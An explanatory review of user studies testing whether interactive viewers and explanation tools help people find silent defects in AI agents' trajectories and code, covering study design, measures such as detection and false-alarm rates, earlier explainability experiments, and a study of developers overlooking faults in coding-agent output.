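# Do interactive tools for inspecting AI agent trajectories help people find defects?

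## What an agent trajectory contains and how viewers are tested

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code, searching the web or editing files, with little human direction. Each run leaves a long record, called a trajectory, of the model's text, its actions and their results. People who check the work afterwards often have to start from this record, and companies and research groups have built many interactive tools, called viewers, for reading, searching or replaying it. Researchers have begun to run user studies, often with fewer than 20 participants, to learn whether viewers help people find real faults or only make the record more pleasant to read.

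*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, the independent evaluator METR and others, describes an agent as a system that uses tools, runs in a loop and works out for itself how to reach a goal. A tool here is any outside function the model can call, such as a web browser or a code runner. On each pass through the loop, the model receives the conversation so far and writes a response, which may include a tool call. The surrounding software runs any tool called and adds the result to the conversation before the next pass.

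### A short run with a silent defect

The full record of one run is its trajectory. Suppose a shop manager wants to know which of four sales regions had the highest average order value last year. An invented trajectory might go like this:

1. The manager's instruction names a file of orders and asks for the region with the highest average.
2. The agent's written reasoning sets out a plan: load the file, group the orders by region, compare the averages.
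3. The agent calls a file-reading tool.
4. The tool result contains the column names, a preview of the table and a short note: rows 1 to 1,000 of 24,310.
5. The agent calls a code runner to average the loaded rows. The result puts North first, at $84.
6. The final answer names North.

The file is in date order, so the first 1,000 rows cover only the first half of January. Over the whole year, South comes first, so the answer is wrong. Yet nothing crashed, and an automatic check that the answer names one of the four regions would pass.

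A defect is a real fault in the agent's result, behaviour, program or test environment, as judged independently of the person reading the record. The truncated file is a silent defect because no error message or failed check reveals it. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar defects from real work, based on interviews with 12 researchers and research engineers who use coding agents daily or nearly so. One found by accident that an agent had set a sampling limit to 20 when the experiment needed 2,000. Another lost an experiment to one wrong if-statement, and noticed only because an expert in that field could tell that the result was suspicious.

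*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives the trajectory a formal definition, for agents whose conversation only ever grows:

$$\tau = C_1 \oplus \bigoplus_{k=1}^{K} \left(G_k \oplus R_k\right)$$

$C_1$ is the opening context with the instructions, $G_k$ is what the model generates at step $k$ (reasoning, text and tool calls), $R_k$ is what the environment returns, and $\oplus$ joins pieces end to end (the large one does so for every step from the first to the last, $K$). The definition includes the tool results because they influence everything the model writes afterwards, and they also matter to a human checker. In the orders example, the decisive evidence is in $R_1$, so a viewer that displayed only the reasoning and the final answer would leave it out. A trace is the part or version of a trajectory that an interface displays, and a person can only find what the trace contains or leads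 to.

### Why nobody reads everything

Real runs are much longer than the invented one, which fits on half a page. Transluce, which makes Docent, a system for analysing agent transcripts, notes that a single transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) covers 3,973 trajectories of coding agents on a standard set of software repair tasks, and the raw files average 35,664 lines and about 3 million characters. At six characters to a word and 250 words a minute, reading one run would take roughly 34 hours. A reader would skip much of it, but has to know what is safe to skip.

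The tasks are also getting longer. METR measures a model by its time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs, and METR adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. So a checker may have to review an hour or two of agent work that would have taken a colleague two working days. The people Suh and colleagues interviewed had runs lasting from under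 30 minutes to over 19 hours, and typically spent between half an hour and more than two hours making sense of one.

There are also many runs to read. METR's standard evaluation of a single model involves about 1,000. Dubois and colleagues say that reading every transcript in a large dataset is impractical. They recommend reading a sample, with some transcripts read in full and others only at the start and end. This saves time but can miss the cause of a failure. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) collects failed runs from several sources to test whether the root fault can be located. Across those sources, the median run length ranges from 51 to 257.5 steps, and the median distance from the root fault to the end of the run ranges from 24 to 186 steps. Someone who reads only the last ten steps will therefore usually miss the fault and see only its consequences.

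### Clutter and gradual disclosure

Length matters more when the relevant lines don't stand out. Clutter is displayed detail that makes the relevant evidence harder to find, and much of a trajectory can be clutter for any given question. *SearchAuditor* (2026) analyses 1,243 failed runs of web-searching agents, in which the average trajectory has 65,100 tokens, about three quarters of them tool output. Which details are clutter depends on the question. In the orders example, the row count is clutter to someone who wants to know the agent's plan, but decisive evidence for checking whether the answer is right.

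The usual remedy for long trajectories is progressive disclosure, in which the viewer opens with an overview and shows detail only when the user asks for it. For example, *Graphectory Viewer* merges repeated actions into shared nodes of a graph, reducing the average trajectory to about 35 nodes, or one for every thousand lines.

Gradual disclosure helps people find a silent defect only if something in the overview draws them to the right place or they already suspect what to look for. In the orders run, an overview might reduce step 4 to "loaded the orders file" with a green tick, which is accurate but gives viewers no reason to click. Suh and colleagues raise a related problem with asking an agent to explain its own run. They say follow-up questions work when people know what they want to retrieve, but much of the difficulty is discovering what deserves attention.

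### How researchers test a viewer

Many projects begin with a formative study, in which researchers interview or observe people to learn what they need before designing the tool. The 12 interviews for *Atlas* are an example. A formative study can establish that people have a problem, but showing that the tool solves it requires a later comparison with a baseline, which is the interface or log that people would otherwise use.

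In a within-subject design, every participant uses both the new viewer and the baseline. Comparing each person's results on the two interfaces largely removes the effect of differences in skill, so the study needs fewer participants. However, the first session can affect the second because people improve with practice, get tired, and remember answers. Researchers address these carry-over effects by counterbalancing. Half the participants start with one interface and half with the other, and researchers also vary which runs are shown in which interface.

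In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) followed this design closely with eight participants. They recorded two agent runs of each of two research tasks, training an image classifier and improving a prompt for medical questions. For each run they wrote 14 or 15 questions on matters such as what the agent had done, how long things took and which files it produced. Each participant answered questions on one run per task, using AgentGUI for one and the agent's own dashboard for the other. Four started with AgentGUI. Participants took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard (p = 0.023, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 2% of the time if the interfaces made no difference). Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though a single dashboard score of 50% contributed to that gap.

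The study is careful for one with eight participants, and its baseline was fair because both interfaces offered the same categories of information. However, the quiz included guidance on where to find the relevant information, which limits what can be concluded from the results. The guidance sensibly removed noise from unfamiliar menus, but it also removed most of the search, which is the hard part when a defect is silent and nobody has written a question about it.

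In a between-group design, each participant uses only one of the interfaces, so using one can't affect how they perform with the other. *AgentStepper* (2026), on a debugger for software agents, split twelve participants this way, and the control group read the logs in a file viewer of their choice. The drawback is that two or three unusually able people in one group can produce the whole difference between groups, so the design needs more participants than most of these studies have.

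The choice of baseline can affect a test's result as much as the viewer's design does. Almost any organised display should beat a raw file of 35,000 lines on some questions. Beating a competent existing viewer, or a text editor with good search used by someone who works in it every day, is stronger evidence that a new viewer helps.

Researchers must also decide whether to seed defects, by planting known faults in a run or program, or to use naturally occurring ones. Seeding makes scoring simple because the researchers know exactly how many faults there are and where. But planted faults may be cruder than natural ones, and participants who expect a planted fault search harder than they would at work. Naturally occurring defects avoid these problems, but nobody has a complete list of them, so someone has to establish independently what the defects are, and experts may disagree. Dubois and colleagues,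 writing about automated detectors, recommend several human raters for subjective judgements, ideally blind to the detector's output and to the result the researcher hopes for. The same precautions make sense when people use a viewer to find defects.

Some studies add think-aloud sessions, in which participants say what they are thinking as they work. This is often the only way to learn why someone scrolled past the line that showed the defect. Talking can slow people down or make them more methodical, so timings from these sessions deserve some caution.

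### What they measure

The detection rate is the share of existing defects that participants find. A false alarm is a report of a defect where there is none. Studies that give only the number of problems participants reported count correct reports and false alarms together, so a higher number may not mean that participants found more defects.

Take 20 runs, 10 of them faulty, and ask readers to flag the faulty ones.

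| Reader | Runs flagged | Truly faulty | False alarms | Detection rate | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a plain log | 8 | 7 | 1 | 70% | 10% |
| With a new viewer | 14 | 7 | 7 | 70% | 70% |
| Flags everything | 20 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

The person using the new viewer found no more faulty runs than the person reading the plain log, despite reporting 14 problems to the other's 8. The viewer's user also flagged sound runs as often as faulty ones, so those flags didn't help tell the two apart. A count of reported problems can therefore mislead, and so can the detection rate alone, because a reader who flags every run scores 100%.

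An even mix of faulty and sound runs also makes every reader's flags look more reliable than they would be if faults were rare. Suppose only 10 runs in 200 are faulty and the plain-log reader's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. That reader still finds 7 faulty runs but also flags 19 of the 190 sound ones, so nearly three in four flags are wrong.

The time people take to review a trajectory is simple to record but easy to misread, because they can finish faster by checking less. Accuracy should be measured alongside time, and this is even more important when measuring confidence. If a viewer makes people more confident in their verdicts without making the verdicts better, they will probably over-rely on the agent, accepting its output when it is wrong.

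Studies often use two questionnaires. People use the NASA-TLX, a workload form from the US space agency, to rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance. On the System Usability Scale, they rate their agreement with ten statements about a product on five levels, which gives a score from 0 to 100 (not a percentage). Both record how the work felt, so a low workload score could equally mean that a viewer made checking easier or that it led people to stop checking early.

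To compare results across studies, researchers often convert a difference between groups into Hedges' g:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2) - 9}\right)\frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

$M_1$ and $M_2$ are the group averages, $s$ is the standard deviation pooled over both groups, and the bracket corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the effect. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If two groups of six people take 30 and 24 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 8, the uncorrected difference is 0.75 and g is about 0.69, between medium and large. But the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 1.9, so the data are compatible with a very large benefit and also with some harm.

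### Liking, understanding, finding and repairing

These measures cover four different outcomes, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. The first is whether people like a viewer. *TraceView* (2026) evaluates a tool for labelling and displaying the runs of program-repair agents through a survey of five researchers, who found it useful for scanning trajectories and following repairs. That finding is relevant to whether people would adopt the tool, but it does not show whether they would catch more faults with it.

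People may also become better able to say correctly what the agent did. The AgentGUI quiz measured this directly. The *Atlas* evaluation used self-reports from 14 researchers, who each reviewed two long runs, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat-and-files workspace, and rated the agent's decisions as more transparent with Atlas. But people can find a run transparent and still describe it incorrectly. Even a correct description may not be enough to find a defect, since someone could describe every step of the orders run accurately, from the plan to the averages, and still believe that North came first.

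Finding the defect means noticing that the tool loaded only 1,000 of 24,310 rows and understanding why that makes the answer wrong. To repair it, the reader also has to work out whether the limit comes from the tool's default setting or the agent's call, change the right one, rerun the task and confirm that the new answer covers the full year. A person can find the defect but fail to repair it. Someone can also rerun the agent and get a correct answer by luck without learning what was wrong, which leaves the fault in place for the next file.

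## Earlier explanation tools for predictive models and game-playing agents

Researchers were testing whether a good display helps people find faults in an AI system well before language models could act as agents. They began with predictive models, which use facts about a case (its features) to make one prediction, such as whether a person earns a high income. The displays show how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction. These models leave no trajectory, because they make each prediction in a single step. Later studies moved on to agents that play games or drive simulated cars, whose trajectories people can inspect.

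### Data scientists and faulty data

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran an early experiment on whether seeing a model's workings makes people better at using it. They varied the number of features in the model and whether people could see inside it. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) reports that people found it easier to work out what a model would predict when it had few features, but neither change affected their willingness to follow its predictions. It also reports that too much transparency could lead people to follow the model when it was wrong, because they had too much information to take in. This overreliance would not have shown up in a quiz on how the model worked.

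Kaur and colleagues then tested eleven data scientists who work with such models at a large technology company. They planted defects in 1994 US census data and trained a model on it to predict who earned more than $50,000. Each participant explored the data and the model with one of two popular tools. Six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so that a person can plot and read each one. Five used SHAP, which divides each prediction of a more complex model into contributions from the features.

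One defect imitated a common way of filling in missing values. The researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average, 38, which created a spike at 38 in the chart of age against income. Four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were three names for the same kind of job. On average, participants caught 2.5 of six problems, even though the scoring generously counted any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike but accepted it as reasonable, commenting, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

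A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience had similar results. About half of them saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but few voiced any suspicion, and they rated it just as ready for use as the others did. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of participants rated the model favourably. More experienced people were less easily misled.

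Neither study had a group working without a tool, so neither shows whether the tools made people better or worse at finding defects. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) later made that comparison in a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners. People with access to interpretability tools spent about a fifth of the time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model, so the tools would have looked helpful if the study had measured only time. The researchers explain the result by bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough.

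### Searching an agent's behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives the state of its world, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, so that it collects more reward. The resulting trajectory contains states and actions but no written reasoning. Someone who wants to know why a simulated car changed lanes has to infer the reason from its behaviour or rely on an explanation from another program.

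The simplest remedy is a highlights reel. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, scores each state $s$ by how much the choice of action matters there:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the future reward if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. A state gets a high score if one action leads to a crash and another to safety, and the user watches clips of the top-scoring moments.

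Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, let users choose the clips themselves. In a highway simulation, drop-down menus set how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. Suppose a user wants clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, gets clear of it at some point and finishes in lane 4. The program turns the request into a logical formula and searches a library of recorded drives for matches:

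$$(\text{lane 1} \wedge \text{behind}) \wedge F\,\neg\text{behind} \wedge F\,G\,\text{lane 4}$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", $\neg$ means "not", $F$ means "at some point" and $G$ means "from then on". In a first study, 40 people recruited online matched queries to clips and written descriptions. They got about 90% right on four of the six questions, compared with 25% for guessing. So ordinary users can understand the menus, which they must do before they can find anything with them.

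In the second study, the car had a planted defect. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken an AI course looked for the trigger while thinking aloud in front of one of the researchers. Eight used ASQ-IT and five used HIGHLIGHTS. After a warm-up on a different fault, they watched two clips of the faulty car, learned that it was trying to collide, and proposed possible triggers, which they then tested with their tool.

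Four of the eight ASQ-IT users gave the exact trigger as their final answer, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. With so few people, a result at least this lopsided would occur more than half the time even if the tools were equally good. The users' progress toward those answers is more informative. The HIGHLIGHTS group started ahead, with four of the five including the exact trigger among their guesses after the two clips, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users. Three of those four later replaced it with a broader answer that was only partly right. HIGHLIGHTS users watched an average of 47 clips in this last stage, compared with 30 for ASQ-IT users, but they couldn't request the clips that would have settled the question. One ASQ-IT user ruled out the simpler explanations by requesting clips with both conditions, then clips with the car above another in other lanes, then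 clips with lane 2 alone.

HIGHLIGHTS users also complained that the clips clustered around near-crashes and often left out what had led up to them. This happens because the formula favours moments when the choice of action matters most, which are just before a collision, while the trigger may come earlier, at a moment that looks unremarkable. A viewer that summarises a long trajectory by its most important steps could leave out a root cause in the same way.

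Search seems to have helped people test ideas they already had, which fits what the *Atlas* interviews suggested about follow-up questions. The study is weaker evidence about finding defects, because participants already knew that the car was faulty and what it was doing wrong. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) tested something closer to an open-ended hunt for defects. Its system explains an agent's decisions in plain language and lets users edit what the agent observes to see how its behaviour changes. Seven developers identified 20.9% more abnormal behaviours and limitations with it than with a baseline method. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small and the count may include false alarms.

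### Showing how it could have gone otherwise

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different outcome. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) generates such explanations for car crashes in a highway simulation. It takes the last five actions before a crash and searches for altered sequences that would have avoided it. The search uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate sequences and keeps the best. It favours sequences with few and small changes, made as late as possible, that would still work if the other cars behaved differently.

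In the user study, 60 people recruited online saw ten crashes with explanations. One group saw which past action to change and what the car should have done instead, while the comparison group saw only which action to change. Both groups then saw nine new crashes without explanations and had to pick which action, if changed, could have prevented each crash, and the right replacement for it.

The full explanations did not improve participants' performance. Those who had seen them picked the right action in 42.59% of cases, against 42.22% in the comparison group. If the groups were equal in size, that is 115 correct answers out of 270 against 114. They chose a replacement that prevented the crash in 17.03% of cases, against 18.5%. Even so, they reported more confidence in their understanding of the agent (p = 0.034) and rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable. The evidence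 on confidence is not strong, because the researchers compared eight ratings and none of the differences would survive a strict correction for that many comparisons. The same combination of more confidence and no better performance appears again with Magentic-UI, an interface for a language-model agent.

This test measured what people had learned about the agent from ten examples. A person using a viewer has the explanation of the run they are inspecting on screen, and might do better. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) set a task closer to that situation, in which people judged the same agents that the explanations described.

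The agents played Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at descending aliens. The researchers had deliberately made one agent defective by masking the ship in the images it received, so it had no information about its own position. The two agents scored about the same. Sixty people without machine-learning expertise watched a video of each agent and said which one was malfunctioning. They then studied 20 explanations, ten per agent, and noted for each one which objects the agent seemed to take into account. After seeing a chart of their own answers, they judged the agents again.

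For half of the participants, each explanation was a generated picture of the game, changed just enough for the agent to choose a different action, with the changes highlighted. The share of this group who picked the faulty agent rose from 57% to 90%. None of them had named the exact flaw after the videos, and 60% did after the explanations. The other half saw real frames in which the agent had chosen a different action, each the closest match from a library of 25 million. The share of this second group who picked the faulty agent fell from 63% to 47%, though the drop could be chance. In the same group, 17% named the exact flaw, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing.

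The generated pictures contained fewer irrelevant changes than the real frames. In the generated pictures for the faulty agent, the ship never moved, so the same clue appeared repeatedly. The real frames often differed from the original in many places at once, with aliens added or removed, and sometimes the ship had moved too, which hid the flaw. People in a separate test rated the generated pictures as less realistic than actual game images (4.0 against 5.0 out of 6), but they were still useful, and their lower realism did less harm than the clutter in the real frames.

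Of the studies of trained agents so far, this one has the clearest evidence that an explanation can help people find a defect, but it tested only one flaw in one game. Participants also knew that exactly one of two agents was faulty, and they chose the cause from a list of four. Someone checking real work isn't told whether an agent is faulty or given a list of possible causes.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, used a similar idea to explain why an agent failed to make coffee in a simple game world. The recipes included odd ingredients, such as lava, so that people couldn't guess the answer from common sense. The researchers trained the agent in a fixed layout, then changed the layout so that the agent failed. All 70 participants watched a video of the failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each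 snapshot came with a generated image of the state in which the agent would have taken the right action. The researchers generated these images with a model trained to work backwards from a desired result to the situation before it.

Participants named the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it. Those with the extra images were right 64.86% of the time, against 26.52% for those without. The two groups took about the same time per case (3.55 minutes with the images and 3.68 without), but those with the images reported more trust and less mental effort. Unlike in the ACTER study, the group that gave better ratings also answered more accurately.

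Still, the task suited the explanation unusually well. The agent had trained only in the unaltered layout, so the generated images mostly showed the world before the tampering. Participants could find the change by comparing these images with the altered version. A person checking a coding agent rarely has such a picture of the correct result, and if they did, they would often not need to search for defects.

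### A procedure instead of a new display

People can also have all the evidence and not know how to go through it. The US Army devised the after-action review to debrief soldiers after training. The group discusses what was supposed to happen, what happened, why, and what to learn from it. AAR/AI adapts this procedure for reviewing an AI agent's decisions. In two earlier studies by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants said it helped them organise their thoughts, and they showed that some of the agent's predictions were false.

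In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) then measured whether the procedure helps people find more defects. Their 65 participants knew strategy games but had never taken a course in AI. They watched a replay of an agent losing a simplified game of StarCraft II. The replay paused at two decisions, and each time everyone saw the same diagram of the agent's planning, which showed moves it had considered, the states it predicted would follow and the odds of winning. The diagrams contained ten known defects. One was a prediction that the opponent would have two new troops of a certain type in the next round, although the opponent's only building for making them could produce just one per round.

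Everyone marked whatever looked like a problem. The review group also answered set questions about what the agent had done, why, and what they would change. They had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, while the comparison group moved around it freely.

| | With the review procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Detection rate | 23.3% | 8.0% |
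| Share of reports that matched a known defect | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The review group found almost three times as many defects, with no change to the display. More people in that group found each of the ten defects, including one that nobody in the comparison group found. A larger share of their reports was correct, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.046). They also made more reports that matched none of the ten defects, by rough arithmetic about 11 per person, against five or six in the comparison group. Some of these may have pointed to real faults outside the researchers' list, since the tutorial told participants that anything they thought was a problem was one.

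Part of the gain may come from more time and effort. Participants could spend from 10 to 40 minutes on each decision, and the set questions gave the review group more to do. The procedure could still be useful, since it may work by slowing people down. But even with its help, people missed more than three-quarters of the defects in diagrams they had been asked to search for faults.

### Why some planted faults were easy to see

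Detection rates in these studies depend heavily on which faults the researchers chose. The coffee experiment makes this plain, because the same people looked for four different changes with the same display:

| Change to the agent's world | Correct with the extra images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
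| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |

Someone who knows the recipe naturally checks the things in it, not an object outside it. Without the extra images, one person in 33 got this case right, fewer than the one in 16 expected from guessing. The images raised that to 27%, but most people still missed a change they could in principle see. If Singh and colleagues had used only the first two changes, the tool would have looked like a nearly complete solution.

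Olson and colleagues struggled to create a flaw that was hidden, but not too well hidden, and tried several before settling on masking the ship in the agent's input. An agent that received only half of the screen played only in that half, which was obvious from the video. Without the bullets in its input, the agent spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. Removing the barriers from the input made no difference, because the agent had learned where they were during training. Masking the ship worked because the flaw wasn't apparent from either the score or the video. For that agent, the researchers also chose a setting that made the changes in the generated pictures easier to see, so the 90% success rate may partly reflect how well the explanation suited the flaw.

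Khanna and colleagues started with defects that occurred naturally in their agent, which makes their test more realistic. But they exaggerated the defects whose effects were too small to notice easily, and detection rates might have been even lower without this change.

The wording of a question can also help people notice a fault. In the study of data scientists, the researchers asked directly whether the model would work on current data, and 10 of 11 participants recognised that it might not, because it was trained on 1994 data. This was the best result for any of the six problems. For the duplicated job categories, the researchers asked only how type of employer related to income, and 10 of 11 participants answered without noticing anything wrong.

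## How often people miss defects in a coding agent's work without a trajectory viewer

A developer who gets finished code back from an agent has no warning that something has gone wrong, unlike most participants in the studies of game-playing agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people in that position deal with a silent defect. Participants had the code, a chat with the agent and a place to run tests, but no viewer for the agent's steps. The results therefore give a rough baseline for viewers to improve on.

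### Six small programming tasks

Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate, each did six tasks in two rounds of three. In every task, they asked a coding agent to write one function. Each round had one task in which the agent's code was correct, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. The researchers counterbalanced the order of these conditions across participants, and each person had the same order in both rounds.

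The screen showed a code editor, the agent's replies, a box for prompts and an area for running the code on inputs the participant chose. A task brief listed the requirements with an example, and participants could reopen it at any time. The agent edited the file directly. Before handing over the function, participants had to run automatic checks on it and get a pass. They couldn't see what the checks contained, but the instructions warned that they covered only basic functionality. Correct code and silently defective code both passed. Visibly failing code did not, and a comment explained what was wrong, so nobody could finish that task without dealing with the problem.

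One function, Conflicts, had to merge class times that overlapped in the same room. The agent's version also merged back-to-back classes, because it used `<=` where it needed `<`. It would turn a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 into a single block from 9 to 11. Anyone who tried such a pair would have seen this, but only one of 12 participants fixed it.

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (out of 5) | Mean minutes |
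|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| Attendance | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Waitlist | Keeps the request listed first, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Tags | Separates "HIIT" from "hiit" when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
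| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

### High confidence in faulty code

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). They recognised four others but didn't manage to repair them, so they detected 32 of the 71 (45%). As in the earlier studies, results depended heavily on the choice of defects. The resolution rate ranged from 8% to 75% across six tasks of similar size, a spread that the researchers had not seen in their pilot.

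Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how well people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did to check) and effective oversight (whether they resolved the defect). Perceived and effective oversight differed widely. Participants left 43 defects unresolved, and for 34 of them they rated their confidence at handover 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had performed, but their average confidence on the next silent defect fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

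Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, and this rating was more useful. The 16 participants who resolved one silent defect but not the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the task they got right. The rating didn't work for comparing one person with another, because some people give higher scores in general. But people seem to have some sense of when they have checked less than usual, even if they remain sure of the result.

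Resolved tasks took 10.8 minutes on average and unresolved ones 5.8. Part of that difference must be time spent repairing the defect and testing the repair, which people who never noticed the defect didn't do, so the difference alone doesn't show that people should slow down. The tasks that took longest also didn't have the best results. Participants spent more time on Conflicts than on Billing and did far worse on it.

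Skill in Python mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

The study has no false-alarm rate for the tasks in which the code was correct, so it can't show whether the better checkers were more discerning or just more suspicious. A related experiment partly fills this gap. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result. One assertion was meant to test whether any two numbers in a list were close together, but it skipped pairs with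 equal values, which are as close as two numbers can be. Participants accurately judged 49% of the incorrect assertions and 74% of the correct ones, with confidence of about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

Adding plain-English comments to some assertions didn't improve accuracy overall. People made worse judgements with poor comments than with accurate ones, and they were more confident with poor comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99). A written summary of the agent's work in a trajectory viewer could mislead people in the same way.

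### Where checking broke down

In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants did more than the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect. To find out why this so often failed to reveal the defect, the researchers examined each participant's messages, test inputs, edits and returns to the brief, and traced how far the checking had got.

In the billing task, the function had to add up each member's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled amounts. The agent's version treated refunds as cancellations and ignored them, so a charge followed by an equal refund would give a balance of the full charge instead of zero. The right-hand column below uses this defect to illustrate each stage, while the counts cover all six tasks.

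| Where checking stopped | Unresolved defects | What it would look like in Billing |
|---|---|---|
| At the compulsory check | 6 | Handing over the code once it passes |
| At a generic test | 23 | Rerunning the example from the brief, or asking the agent to "check" the code |
| At a test of the wrong risk | 5 | Trying a cancelled charge, which the code handles correctly |
| At the interpretation | 5 | Trying a charge and a refund, but not realising that the balance is wrong |
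| At the repair | 4 | Spotting the ignored refund, but handing over code that still gets it wrong |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. In just nine, the participant had a test result that revealed the defect, and in four of those they recognised the defect but failed to repair it. These counts depend on judgement, and a second researcher who coded about a quarter of the material agreed with the first 75% of the time. But the gap between 29 and nine is large enough that a fair amount of disagreement wouldn't close it.

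Clutter can't explain much of this pattern, which matters for how viewers are designed. Each task involved a single function, open in the editor, and the brief stated the requirements. The evidence was on the screen throughout, but most people who missed the defect didn't know which part of it to question. A viewer that only makes an agent's work tidier wouldn't solve that problem. One that showed which requirements nobody had tested might do better. The researchers suggest something similar, though they did not build or test it.

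Asking the agent for help didn't necessarily solve the problem. One participant copied the instructions into the chat and told the agent to handle edge cases. Another asked it to write tests and ran them. Such tests can be good, but the person still has to know what they leave out. By contrast, one participant noticed that the example in the brief never mixed upper and lower case, tried mixed-case input, and saw the code fail.

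### Improvement in the second round

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). They did extra checking about equally often, in about 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, but the quality of the checks changed. In the first round, 15 tasks produced a revealing test result, and participants understood the result in 11 of them. In the second, 20 tasks did, and participants understood the result in 19.

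This may show that feedback teaches people to check, but the participants had also practised on three tasks by then and had good reason to expect a trick. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Developers at work seldom get a quick report of everything they missed, so the first-round figure is probably closer to ordinary conditions. Developers may miss even more than that figure suggests, because the participants had been warned that the checks were incomplete.

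The researchers also looked at whether a visible failure makes people more careful. Participants resolved the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference had p = 0.046 in a test that accounted for repeated tasks by the same person. One success may be enough to make people relax again.

However, the 11 tasks came from only six people. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. The paper reports a 40% success rate for all silent defects after a visible failure, which is 14 of 35 tasks, but the two groups' successes, 12 and 1, total 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its score becomes 2 of 11, and a simple exact test on the 35 tasks gives a p-value of about 0.14, compared with the reported 0.02 for the original split. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive,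 and the data don't support a stronger claim.

Seeing a visible failure did not help participants resolve more silent defects overall, either. They resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. This comparison is also confounded, because everyone in the second round had already seen a visible failure in the first.

### Why gaze and pulse did not reveal good checking

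Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that recorded their heart activity and breathing. If these signals had distinguished good oversight from poor oversight, software could in principle have warned people when their attention slipped.

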